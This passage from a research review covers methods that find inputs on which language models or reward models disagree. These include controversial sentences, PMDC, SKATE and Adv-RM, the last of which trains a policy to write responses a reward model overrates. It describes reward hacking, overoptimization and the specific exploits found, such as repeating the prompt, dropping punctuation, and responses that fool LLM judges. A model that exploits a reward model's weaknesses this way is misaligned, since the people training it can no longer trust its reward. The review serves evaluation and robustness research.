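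*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgements* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to text. A language model assigns a probability to any sequence of words, so two models can disagree about which of two sentences is more likely. The researchers asked people which sentence they would be more likely to come across in speech or writing. They used pairs because ratings of single sentences shift with what the rater has just read. The first RewardBench also uses pairs.

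The nine models were two tables of word sequences (2-gram and 3-gram), two recurrent networks (RNN and LSTM) and five transformers (BERT, RoBERTa, XLM, ELECTRA and GPT-2). All are far weaker than current language models, so the ranking matters less today than the method. Every sentence had eight words from a shared vocabulary of 29,157, which allows about $5\times10^{35}$ sequences.

Randomly paired sentences from Reddit did little to show which models best matched human judgment. On 90 such pairs, two models agreed on average 84.5% of the time about which sentence was more probable. No model, from a table of two-word sequences to GPT-2, predicted people's choices significantly better than any other, and none was significantly below the noise ceiling.

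The first remedy was selection, as in gMAD. From 231,725 Reddit sentences, a program picked 360 sentence pairs, ten for each pair of models. In each sentence pair, one model ranked the first sentence in its upper half and the second as low as possible, while the other model did the reverse. For example, ELECTRA gave the higher probability to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand", and GPT-2 to "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him". All ten people who saw the pair chose the sentence about rust. But Vernon Roche is a video game character, and someone who has never heard of him can't easily judge how often Reddit users mention him. Human choices were the right standard for this study because its aim was to predict them. A tester who wants to know which model is correct would need better-informed judges for such a pair.

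The second remedy was to write new sentences. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, but words can't, so the search has no gradient to follow. It starts from a natural sentence $n$ and looks for a sentence $s$ that solves

$$\min_s\;\log p(s\mid m_{\text{reject}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\log p(s\mid m_{\text{accept}})\ge\log p(n\mid m_{\text{accept}})$$

One model has to find the new sentence as improbable as possible, while the other has to find it at least as probable as the original. The search goes through these steps:

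1. Choose one of the eight positions, visiting all of them equally often.
2. Look through the vocabulary for the word that lowers the rejecting model's probability most without breaking the constraint.
3. Put that word in, if there is one, and go on to another position.
4. Stop after eight failed attempts in a row.

The constraint keeps the pair informative. Without it, the search would produce a garbled sentence that both models rate as improbable, and people would agree with both. Because the constraint requires one model to keep accepting the sentence, people may disagree with that model.

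For the simplest models, the program scored all 29,157 possible replacements each time. BERT and its relatives are too slow for that, but they can quickly estimate how well each word would fit a gap. The program used those estimates to pick the most promising replacements and scored only those in full.

The search started from "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" and lowered the sentence's probability under GPT-2 while keeping it acceptable under ELECTRA. The result was "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". Swapping the models' roles produced "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling". Each original sentence therefore gives people three pairs to judge: the original with each new sentence, and the two new sentences with each other.

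### What readers chose

One hundred native English speakers took part in ten groups of ten, and each group read different pairs. The researchers replaced 21 people who had too often failed to prefer a normal sentence to a scrambled version of it. The table's middle column gives the share of pairs on which at least nine of the ten readers agreed.

| Pairs | Near-unanimous | Models significantly below the noise ceiling |
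|---|---|---|
| Random natural sentences | 52.2% | None |
| Natural sentences selected for disagreement | 36.6% | Six: BERT, XLM, LSTM, RNN, 3-gram, 2-gram |
| Two synthetic sentences | 60.0% | Eight: all except GPT-2 |
| A natural sentence and a synthetic version | 67.6% | All nine, on pairs where the model had to accept the synthetic version |

Selected natural sentences exposed more failures than random ones, and synthetic sentences exposed more still. On pairs of synthetic sentences, the RNN and the two tables of word sequences predicted people's choices far less than half the time, so people's choices usually matched the other model's prediction. People agreed least on the selected natural pairs, perhaps because both sentences came from real writers and neither had an obvious flaw. Searching for inputs on which models disagree can evidently lead to cases that human judges find difficult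 too.

The natural sentences that the search had altered revealed errors even in GPT-2, the best model. It gave "We either wish for it or ourselves do" a slightly higher probability than the original, "I always cover for him and make excuses", but all ten readers chose the original. The rejecting model here was the 2-gram table, the weakest of the nine. When the 2-gram table was the rejecting model against GPT-2, people preferred the synthetic sentence in only 22 of 100 judgments, so a weak evaluator can help reveal errors in a strong one.

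These last pairs are closer to MAD competition than to controversial images. The constraint keeps the accepting model's probabilities for the two sentences nearly equal. GPT-2's log-probabilities were −36.15 and −36.46. Counting that as a wrong choice overstates GPT-2's confidence, but a near-tie is still a serious error when all ten readers prefer the same sentence. The reverse test found few errors. When a search changed a sentence to lower a model's probability for it, people generally agreed that it had become less likely.

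Across all pairs, and accounting for readers' confidence, GPT-2 matched people best, followed by RoBERTa and ELECTRA. All nine models were below the noise ceiling. The researchers did not control what text each model was trained on, so the ranking does not show whether architecture, training task or data made the difference.

### Do unnatural inputs matter?

One objection to the synthetic images is that a digit classifier will never be used on static. A discriminative classifier is trained to tell a 3 from a 7, not to tell digits from everything else. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) partly accept this objection in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, although Golan is one of them. They grant that a confident label on a meaningless image reveals a difference between the model and people, but consider it a less direct test of where the model draws the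 line between two categories.

Golan and colleagues replied in their 2020 paper that unusual inputs show how a model generalizes. For example, pet owners mostly photograph their animals with phones, while photographers of wild animals use professional cameras. A network could separate pets from wild animals by the traces that each kind of camera leaves in the image. It would do well on any test set collected in the same way, and might even be more accurate than one that relies on the animals' appearance. Only images from outside that distribution can distinguish the two networks. Golan and colleagues still regard natural images as a necessary test, but they argue that a network with enough parameters can learn to match human labels on such images for the wrong reasons.

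Later research supports the premise that natural inputs often fail to separate models. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that standard and adversarially trained networks make nearly identical predictions of the brain's responses to natural sounds. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compares six models of how similar two faces look. Layers of different models made similar predictions for random faces, but each layer's predictions were clearly distinct from every other model's when the faces were optimized for disagreement.

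In the sentence study, unnatural inputs exposed a real flaw in a popular way to compute a sentence's probability with a model like BERT. The method, pseudo-log-likelihood, adds up how predictable each word piece is from all the others in the sentence. On random natural sentences, it predicted human choices at least as well as an alternative formula that Golan and colleagues had devised. They then synthesized 120 pairs of sentences on which the two formulas disagreed and showed them to 30 people. By the popular formula, "Khrushchev schizophrenic so far disproportionately goldfish fished alone" is far more probable than "I found so many in things and called", but all 30 people judged the second sentence more probable.

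The formula overrates long, rare words because the program splits a word such as "methamphetamine" into several pieces, each easy to guess from the others. Nobody would write the goldfish sentence, but the same error is presumably present in ordinary text with long words and too small to notice. An optimizer that used the formula as its goal would quickly find this error.

Not every strange input leads to so clear a diagnosis. Reznik and colleagues responded to the objection by altering the 130 numbers that control BigGAN, a network that generates photographs, instead of altering pixels. Their program tried 22 settings per round and shifted the next round towards the better ones, a method that needs no gradients from the generator or the classifiers. The images don't always look natural, but all contain object-like forms. The researchers made 1,008 images designed to make four adversarially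 trained classifiers disagree, and 60 people chose between the two disputed labels, such as lion and race car.

People largely agreed with one another. The majority vote of the other nine viewers predicted an individual's choice 85.0–86.8% of the time, while the four classifiers predicted it 48.6–51.3% of the time. The design fixes the classifiers' average at 50%, because the two targeted classifiers give opposite labels on every image and a person has to pick one, so exactly one of the two is right each time. None of the four did better than the rest, although in the researchers' simulations a classifier that matched people's judgments would have scored 85.5–87.9%.

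Classifiers that were not used to make the images give a better idea of the general gap between models and people. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 of them. They agreed with an individual viewer 67.3% of the time on average, while two viewers agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. So the models' failures are not confined to static. But the failures are worst in the models that the search targeted, so a tester who reuses images made against other models will underestimate how badly the tested model can fail.

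For text, Golan and colleagues propose a similar restriction, in which a strong language model could limit the search to well-formed film reviews or medical questions. A tester would then look among these for inputs on which two specialized models disagree. They warn that this is harder than it seems, because every language model they tested assigned some garbled sentences at least as high a probability as the real sentences they were made from.

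## 2024 to 2026: Selecting the responses on which reward models disagree most

A tester who wants only well-formed text can select from responses that language models have already written instead of searching for new sentences. As with gMAD for images, selection requires only the evaluators' scores. Researchers first used selection on text to compare language models, and extended it to reward models in 2026.

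### Instructions that two chatbots answer differently

In *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) adapted MAD competition to chatbots. A first version of the study appeared in 2024 and covered eight models, from GPT-4-Turbo to Vicuna-13B, so the ranking is now out of date. The design still matters because three of the researchers later worked on applying the method to reward models.

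A chatbot produces text rather than a score, so the researchers needed a measure of how much two answers differ. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the lists for the two answers, their similarity is

$$\cos(h_A,h_B)=\frac{h_A\cdot h_B}{\|h_A\|\,\|h_B\|}$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. For each pair of chatbots, a program looked for the instructions whose two answers were least similar.

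The pool held 30,000 instructions each for science, mathematics, writing and coding. Language models had produced them by rewriting 3,000 existing questions per area, which made it less likely that the chatbots had seen them in training. Eight chatbots form 28 pairs, so the program compared 840,000 pairs of answers per area. Thirteen postgraduate volunteers judged only ten pairs of answers for each pair of chatbots, or 280 per area. The Elo system, which also rates chess players, turned their choices into a ranking.

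Choosing by dissimilarity alone produced repetitive tests. In one selection for the writing area, four of the ten instructions were about poetry. The researchers therefore added a term that favours variety among the instructions, and nearly every one then involved a different kind of task.

The overall ranking had the same top five, in the same order, as Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on anonymous answers. The researchers checked the mathematics ranking more strictly by comparing it with seven chatbots' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school problems with known answers. The two rankings differed only in the order of the last two chatbots, whose accuracies were 13.5% and 11.3%. With randomly chosen instructions, the chatbot with the second-highest accuracy came fifth.

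Writing tasks had no answer key, and people tended to prefer longer, more detailed answers. GPT-4-Turbo, which came first, averaged 455 words per response, and ChatGLM3-6B, which came last, averaged 221. Two stories can also be very different and equally good, so a large difference between answers does not mean either chatbot made an error.

### Questions that language models write for one another

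In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), six language models wrote test questions for each other over 50 rounds. In each round, every model wrote a short computer program and a question about what it would print. A question was good if the model that wrote it could answer it and the other models could not.

Running the program gives the correct answer, so the game needs no judge. The writer also supplies nine wrong answers, and each model sees the correct answer with three of them. Because the order and choice of options affect the results, the models answer each question repeatedly with new options until the standard error of their success rate is no more than 0.05. A model that is right half the time has to answer about 100 times. To stop a model from repeating questions, the rules reject any whose embeddings are too close to those of its earlier questions.

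Claude Sonnet 4 won clearly, followed by Claude Sonnet 3.5. More usefully, weaker models could tell these two apart. Gould and colleagues had the other four models write a set of questions, gave the same set to both Sonnets, and got a ranking that barely changed when the Sonnets later wrote questions too. Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always answered one question in the six-model game correctly, while the other four models did so 5% of the time.

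The models also seemed able to write questions that favoured themselves. Among the questions that their writer could answer more than 55% of the time, four of the six models did better on their own questions than their rivals did. Part of this advantage comes from the filter, which removes questions the writer got wrong but keeps those its rivals got wrong. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that all the models may share a blind spot that none of their questions would reveal.

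### Ten reward models and 450 disputed pairs

Luo and colleagues published Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competition (PMDC) in January 2026. It selects pairs of responses and uses an LLM judge to decide which response in each pair is better, because reward models cannot write questions and most of the responses they score have no answer that a program can check.

1. Collect prompts from six public benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, coding, open-ended requests, common misconceptions and everyday situations. Have a language model rewrite them, so that the reward models are less likely to have trained on them.
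2. Draw 1,000 of these prompts at random, and for each one collect responses from five language models, chosen at random from a group of 20.
3. Score all 5,000 responses with each of ten reward models.
4. Rescale each reward model's scores so that its lowest becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1.
5. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, select the ten pairs of responses on which their rescaled margins differ most.
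6. Ask Claude Sonnet 4 which response in each selected pair is better, and turn the 450 verdicts into a ranking.

If $r_A(x,y)$ is reward model A's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the rescaled score is

$$r'_A(x,y)=\frac{r_A(x,y)-\min r_A}{\max r_A-\min r_A}$$

where the minimum and maximum cover all 5,000 responses. The rescaled margin for two responses to the same prompt is $m_A=r'_A(x,y_1)-r'_A(x,y_2)$, and PMDC selects the pairs with the largest values of

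$$|m_A-m_B|$$

One selected pair of responses answers the question of what will happen if a lemming jumps off a cliff. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored the two responses 0.907 and 0.319, a margin of 0.588 for the first. Another reward model, ArmoRM, scored them 0.596 and 0.745, a margin of 0.149 for the second. Because the margins are in opposite directions, the difference between them is their sum, 0.737.

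The formula can select a pair of responses even when both reward models prefer the same one. Margins of 0.9 and 0.1 in the same direction differ by 0.8, more than margins of 0.4 and 0.3 in opposite directions, which differ by 0.7. Luo and colleagues count a win only when exactly one of the reward models agrees with the judge, so a pair that both models order the same way uses a verdict without affecting the ranking of the reward models.

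The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry formula again, but the competitors are now reward models, and each model's strength takes the place of a response's score.

The table shows the result and the RewardBench 2 scores for the seven reward models that appear in Malik and colleagues' list of top performers. Agreement is how often a reward model preferred the same response as Claude on the pairs selected for that reward model's contests.

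| PMDC rank | Reward model | Strength | Agreement | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 2.488 | 91.6% | 75.8 |
| 2 | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 1.271 | 74.8% | 76.7 |
| 3 | Reward-Model-Mistral-7B | 0.753 | 65.3% | – |
| 4 | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.065 | 49.9% | 73.9 |
| 5 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.000 | 48.3% | – |
| 6 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.185 | 44.1% | 73.1 |
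| 7 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | −0.455 | 37.6% | 78.4 |
| 8 | Reward-Model-Deberta-v3-large | −0.507 | 36.7% | – |
| 9 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | −1.007 | 26.0% | 74.7 |
| 10 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | −1.059 | 24.9% | 84.1 |

The best reward model on RewardBench 2 came last. By the formula, it would win only about 3% of selected pairs against the leader.

### Why the agreement rates average 50%

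The ten agreement rates average 49.9%. This average is almost useless for judging how good the reward models are because, as in Reznik and colleagues' test of four classifiers, the design fixes it at 50% whenever the two competitors prefer different responses.

Suppose one reward model is wrong on 1% of ordinary pairs and another on 2%, and they never make the same error. They disagree on 3% of pairs, and the first is right on two-thirds of those, so their agreement rates on disputed pairs are 67% and 33%. With error rates of 10% and 20%, the agreement rates would still be 67% and 33%. A rate of 24.9% therefore does not mean that a reward model is wrong on three-quarters of the responses it scores, and the leader's 91.6% is not its overall accuracy.

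The average suggests that the two reward models preferred the same response in few of the selected pairs. If they had often agreed, the judge would probably have agreed with both more often than with neither, raising the average above 50%.

The columns for agreement rates and strengths summarize the same verdicts, so they could hardly have differed much. Their close match is therefore little evidence that the method is robust, although Luo and colleagues treat it as confirmation.

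### Repeating the contest and checking the judge

When Luo and colleagues ran the contest five times with new samples of prompts and language models, most reward models kept their rank or moved by one place. Rankings based on five response pairs per contest also closely matched those based on 100. The rankings varied much more from run to run when the researchers picked ten response pairs at random for each contest.

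That comparison favours PMDC because random pairs produce fewer usable verdicts. If two reward models disagree on a fifth of random pairs, ten such pairs produce two usable verdicts on average, while ten pairs chosen by PMDC produce close to ten. A fairer control, which Luo and colleagues do not report, would pick ten pairs at random from those on which the two models disagree. It would provide as many usable verdicts without limiting the test to the most extreme differences. A stable ranking may also be wrong, since a judge with a consistent bias will repeat it in all five runs.

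They tested the judge separately, on 200 of the selected pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with Claude on 95% of them and GLM-4-Plus on 96%. Three researchers in natural language processing also judged every pair, and their majority verdict matched Claude's on 94.5%, Gemini's on 92.5% and GLM's on 93%.

These figures make it unlikely that the ranking depends on a peculiarity of Claude. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was tested in nine contests of ten pairs each and agreed with Claude on about 22 of the 90 pairs. If people had overturned 5.5% of the verdicts and every change had gone in its favour, it would have gained about five pairs and reached 30%, still near the bottom. The check cannot rule out a preference that Claude shares with the other two judges and the three people. Luo and colleagues don't report how often the three people agreed with one another, or whether the judges saw each pair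 in both orders.

PMDC also saves fewer verdicts as more reward models are tested. Luo and colleagues report a saving of 95.5% for ten reward models, because PMDC needs 450 verdicts and judging every pair of responses in the pool needs 10,000. An eleventh reward model would need 100 more verdicts in PMDC, but none if every pair had already been judged. For 46 reward models, the formula gives 10,350 verdicts, more than the number of pairs in the pool, although some contests would select the same pair.

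### Why the leader on RewardBench 2 came last

Across the seven reward models with published scores, the rank correlation between PMDC and RewardBench 2 is −0.32. The three models from Skywork's V2 series cause most of the mismatch. The other four are in the same order on both tests, except that the top two, which are less than a point apart on RewardBench 2, swap places. A good explanation should therefore involve something the V2 models have in common.

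Luo and colleagues suggest that fixed benchmarks overestimate how well the 8-billion-parameter V2 model performs on new material. Some independent evidence supports this. A Skywork model lost 13.6 points in Zhilin Wang's JudgeBench test. Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench were less closely related for other developers' reward models than for their own, which may mean that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

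So large a fall is hard to explain by overfitting, however. Most of the prompts in RewardBench 2 were unpublished, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter model ranks first among open reward models on seven benchmarks. In PMDC, it and the 3-billion-parameter version finished below a reward model that OpenAssistant released in 2023. Overfitting alone should make a model lose its lead, but a drop below a much older model is surprising.

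The V2 models may instead have different preferences from the judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists resistance to style biases among the strengths of the series. A reward model that gives little credit for length and formatting will disagree with a judge who values them, most often when two responses are about equally correct. Luo and colleagues criticise some of this behaviour as a bias towards short answers when the question needs a deeper explanation.

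They publish five of the selected pairs, all involving a V2 model. The table gives each reward model's rescaled margin for the response it preferred. Claude disagreed with the V2 model on all five pairs.

| Prompt | V2 model's margin | Rival's margin |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if one lemming jumps off a cliff | 0.588 | 0.149 |
| A funny, inspiring poem for Women's Day | 0.428 | 0.192 |
| The best ending for advice about an aggressive cat | 0.533 | 0.066 |
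| A scenario for using AI in healthcare | 0.540 | 0.290 |
| The light that metals emit at different temperatures | 0.097 | 0.673 |

Several of these verdicts depend on taste, and for the poems it is hard to say what would count as an error. Both responses about the cat choose the same ending, D, for similar reasons, and differ mainly in layout. Both responses about lemmings correctly explain that mass suicide is a myth and that a 1958 Disney film staged it, but Claude preferred the one with more detail about the filming. The responses Claude preferred about lemmings and hot metal begin by calling the question "fantastic" and "excellent", respectively. The V2 models preferred the plainer response both times.

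In the pair about hot metal, by contrast, Claude chose the more accurate response. That response puts a faint red glow at about 530 °C, which is close to the true value, while the one that the V2 model slightly preferred has metal starting to glow dull red at about 1,227 °C. Luo and colleagues, however, defend Claude's choice on the grounds of teaching style. The judge's instructions allowed it to return only a choice, so the reasons printed beside the verdicts are the researchers' interpretation.

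Five chosen examples cannot settle the matter for all 450 pairs. It would help to know how often Claude picked the longer response and to see a separate ranking for mathematics and coding, where answers can be right or wrong, but Luo and colleagues report neither. Rewriting the prompts made the separate ranking harder to produce, because a changed question no longer matches the benchmark's answer key.

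Selection may then magnify a difference in preference. If the V2 models strongly prefer brief responses, the pairs with the largest differences in margin will tend to contain one brief and one detailed response. That single preference could decide most of the 90 pairs in which each V2 model appears, even if it rarely matters in ordinary use. PMDC has no equivalent of the variety term that Feng and colleagues added after finding too much poetry. On the published evidence, a shared preference amplified by selection explains the V2 models' low rank at least as well as overfitting does, and both may have contributed.

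### How one extreme score can change the test

The rescaling step creates another problem, which a made-up example can show. Reward models A and B both give scores from 0 to 10 to almost every response in the pool. They disagree about two pairs:

| Pair | A's raw margin | B's raw margin | Difference after rescaling | Difference if A scores one other response −90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 for response 1 | 1 for response 2 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
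| Second | 0.5 for response 1 | 8 for response 2 | 0.85 | 0.805 |

When both reward models have a range of 10, A's margin of 8 becomes 0.8 and B's margin of 1 becomes 0.1, so the first pair has the larger difference and PMDC selects it first. Suppose A also gives one garbled response elsewhere in the pool a score of −90. A's range grows to 100, and all its rescaled margins shrink to a tenth of their size. PMDC now ranks the second pair far ahead, although both models' raw scores for the responses in the two pairs are unchanged.

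In the second case, nearly every selected pair will be one on which B has a strong preference and A has almost none. If strong preferences are usually right, B will win most of these pairs, and the judge will never see the few on which A was confident and right. But if B is confidently wrong about a certain kind of response, the contest will expose B's errors while hiding similar errors by A. Either way, the result depends partly on a response that the judge may never see. Such outliers are plausible because reward models can give extreme scores even to gibberish.

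This argument rests on the formula rather than on measurements of the ten reward models. Luo and colleagues do not report the ranges of their raw scores, so readers cannot tell how much rescaling affected the ranking. The published examples show some one-sided selection. In the pair about hot metal, for example, ArmoRM's margin accounts for 87% of the difference. But in the other four examples the V2 model had the larger margin and still lost, so compressed margins do not explain those losses. If anything, these examples suggest that the contests tested the V2 models mainly on their own strongest preferences.

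### Retraining on the disputed pairs

Luo and colleagues also used disputed pairs as training data, as Wang and Ma had done for image metrics. They further trained a reward model based on ArmoRM, using 4,500 selected pairs with Claude's verdicts as labels. They report that its overall score on RewardBench 2 rose from 0.568 to 0.599.

That second figure is inconsistent with the scores on the benchmark's six parts. Scores rose by 7.1 points on ties, 4.5 on mathematics, 1.5 on precise instruction following and 1.1 on factuality, but fell by 5.4 on focus and 1.6 on safety. RewardBench 2's overall score is the plain average of the six, which matches the reported 0.568 before retraining but is only 0.580 after it, so the gain is 1.2 points rather than 3.1.

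The largest gain was on ties, which has 102 prompts, and the largest loss was on focus, which has 495. Weighted by number of prompts, the average falls slightly, from 0.608 to 0.602. Luo and colleagues attribute the losses to the training set's small size and limited coverage.

The researchers did not train a second copy on 4,500 randomly chosen pairs labeled by the same judge, so even a solid gain could have come from more training on Claude's preferences rather than from selecting disputed pairs. The retraining studies on image metrics also lacked this control.

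## 2025 to 2026: Training language models to find responses that reward models score wrongly

PMDC can expose only the errors that its pool of existing responses triggers. During reinforcement learning, a policy's responses keep changing and can become unlike any in that pool. Since 2025, researchers have imitated this process by training or steering a language model to write responses that a reward model scores wrongly. They then use those responses to repair the reward model.

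### Earlier uses of disagreement in training

As early as 2017, researchers used disagreement between reward models to choose which questions to ask people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents from human comparisons of short video clips. They fitted several reward models to these comparisons, then asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions varied most.

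*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao and colleagues, 2023) measured what happens when a policy trains against a fixed reward model for too long. Human grading at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then trained policies against the smaller models. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell, an effect researchers call overoptimization.

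One remedy is to train the policy on the average score of several reward models, or on the average minus a multiple of their standard deviation. If three models give a response scores of 5, 1 and 0, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.2. Subtracting half the standard deviation leaves 0.9, while a response that all three score 2 keeps its score of 2. An ensemble like this cannot correct an error that all its models make. Separate 2023 studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues found that such ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it.

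### Rewarding a policy for splitting two reward models

Ensembles steer a policy away from disagreement. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead trained a policy to seek it out. Their method, Adv-RM, comes from NVIDIA and Georgia Tech. It needs a reward model to test, $R_1$, and a second one for comparison, $R_2$, both rescaled to have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (One extreme score distorts this scale much less than it distorts PMDC's.)

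The simplest version would reward the policy for the size of the gap $|R_1-R_2|$, provided that $R_1$ stays above a threshold $T(x)$. The threshold is the average score that $R_1$ gives the starting model's responses to the same prompt. But two reward models can disagree strongly about a response that both consider good. Bukharin and colleagues wanted responses that really are bad, so they gave $R_2$ a much larger weight:

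$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\[2pt] R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. The constant $C$ is meant to give any response below the threshold a lower reward than any response above it. Because $R_1$ also appears in the lower line, a policy still below the threshold gets a higher reward as it moves towards it.

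Three made-up responses show what each part does, with $\lambda=10$ and a threshold of 0:

| Response | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Plain gap | $R_1-10R_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models like it, one far more | 6 | 2 | 4 | −14 |
| Only $R_1$ likes it | 1 | −2 | 3 | 21 |
| Neither likes it | −3 | −6 | 3 | 57 |

The plain gap ranks the first response highest, and that response is probably fine. The weighted formula ranks the third highest, but that response is no evidence against $R_1$ because $R_1$ also scores it low. Adding the threshold rules out the third response and leaves the one $R_1$ probably overrates.

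The policy starts as the chatbot Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It writes four responses per prompt, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called RLOO compares each response's reward with the average of the other three. A filter then keeps the responses that pass the threshold and whose $R_1-\lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the starting model's average.

In MAD competition's terms, $R_1$ is the defender and $R_2$ the attacker, but the two methods differ in most of the details:

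| | MAD competition | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the defender | Equal for both images | Above average for the response found, lower for the ordinary response |
| Score from the attacker | As high as possible in one image, as low as possible in the other | As low as possible for the response found |
| What the search changes | The pixels of one image | The weights of a language model |
| What the search needs | Gradients of both metrics | Scores only |
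| Result that refutes the defender | People clearly prefer either image | The adjudicator prefers the ordinary response |

For a model used to rank responses, a successful Adv-RM pair exposes a more serious error than a MAD pair does, because the defender has ranked two responses in the wrong order rather than only missed a difference. Adv-RM's objective is even closer to the one Golan and colleagues used to rewrite sentences. With $\lambda$ near 10, Adv-RM also mostly searches for low scores from one model under a constraint set by the other.

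### What the search found

Bukharin and colleagues first tested Adv-RM with a gold reward model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had done. They trained $R_1$ and $R_2$ on the same gold labels, changing only the order of the data. They counted an attack as a strict success if $R_1$ scored the response above average while the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts. Training a policy against $R_1$ alone for three times the best number of steps succeeded on 1.3% of them. Two older attacks, one replacing words with synonyms and the other changing the style of the text, never succeeded. The overtrained policy's responses often had quirks such as too much formatting but were otherwise good.

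On the training prompts, the strict success rate was 92.9%. It was 73.3% without the filter, 16.4% without the extra weight on $R_2$, and zero without the threshold. Bukharin and colleagues don't say whether they removed these parts one at a time or cumulatively, so removing the weighting may not by itself explain the 16.4%. Still, the order of the results fits the made-up example above, in which selecting by plain disagreement yields a good response and searching without a threshold yields one that no reward model overrates.

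They also measured how well disagreement predicts quality. On ordinary responses from the starting model, the correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05. On the responses that Adv-RM found, where disagreement was much higher, it was −0.70. Extreme disagreement was therefore a good sign of a low gold score, but small differences in disagreement predicted almost nothing. That may be one reason why subtracting the standard deviation during training has had limited success, since most of the time the subtraction adds noise. The gold scores came from a reward model, and nobody has shown that the correlations would hold for human ratings.

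The main test used three reward models that were then among the best on RewardBench. Four people compared 50 pairs per method without knowing which method produced which response. Two LLM judges also compared pairs in both orders, and an attack counted as successful only if the judge preferred the ordinary response both times. The last column gives the human-judged success rate of a policy overtrained on the target reward model alone.

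| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3 405B | Overtrained policy, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

With 50 pairs, the human figures for the two Nemotron models have a standard error of 5 to 6 points, so the difference between them could be chance. The gap over the overtrained policy is far too large to be chance.

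Each reward model had its own weakness. Skywork's gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model gave them to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter one gave them to responses without punctuation. The Skywork model later came first in PMDC. Ordinary chatbots rarely answer a question by repeating it, so a contest among their responses had little chance of exposing the Skywork model's weakness.

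A tester who relied on Llama 405B alone would have concluded from the 24% in the table that the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model resists most attacks, but people judged that 83% had worked. Part of the difference may come from the rule about both orders, which counts an attack as failed when the judge is undecided. Bukharin and colleagues also suspect that the responses fool LLM judges.

The attacks rarely worked on other reward models. A few carried over in tests involving the Skywork model, and none did between the two Nemotron models. Similarly, Zhang, Li and colleagues found in 2022 that images altered to mislead one quality metric mostly left other metrics unaffected. Part of the Nemotron result follows from the experiment's design, because the attack on the larger model used the 70-billion-parameter model as $R_2$ and rewarded the policy for writing responses that $R_2$ scored low.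 The result therefore doesn't show that the two models share few weaknesses, and Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss responses that both overrate.

### Retraining on the responses found

Bukharin and colleagues repair the reward model without new human labels. They pair each response the attack finds with an ordinary response to the same prompt that scores above the starting model's average, and mark the ordinary one as preferred. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. Then they attack the new model and repeat. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

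The automatic labels are reliable only if the attack finds real failures. If people would reject a fifth of the supposed failures, as with the largest reward model above, a fifth of the new labels are doubtful. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attributed to a lack of variety in the responses the attack found. Feng and colleagues had run into the same problem when selecting instructions for chatbots.

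To test whether the repair helps in training, the researchers used reward models and policies with 8 billion parameters and compared the policies' responses with the starting model's on 128 prompts. The policy trained with an ordinary reward model improved for a while and then got worse, while the one trained with the retrained reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. In the experiment with gold labels, the policy's best score was only slightly higher than with the ordinary reward model, so the repair mostly reduces the damage from training for too long.

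RRM, which adds randomly chosen responses taken from other prompts as bad examples, also performed well, although training with it was less stable. The retraining studies on image metrics and PMDC lacked this kind of control. The comparison suggests that the choice of examples matters, not just their number, though the two methods also build the pairs differently.

Retraining barely changed the score on the first RewardBench, which rose from 83.3 to 84.0, so a developer looking only at that benchmark would have seen little reason to prefer the retrained model. Adv-RM also takes much more computing. Ordinary training of the reward model and policy took 224 hours on A100 chips. Each round of Adv-RM adds another 224 hours because it trains another policy and reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672 hours.

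*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets up a similar contest for reward models that judge a solution step by step. A generator is trained to change a correct reasoning step into an incorrect one that the reward model will accept. The payoffs depend on whether the changed step is actually wrong, so the contest doesn't need a second reward model to suggest which responses are bad.

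### Searching with only one reward model

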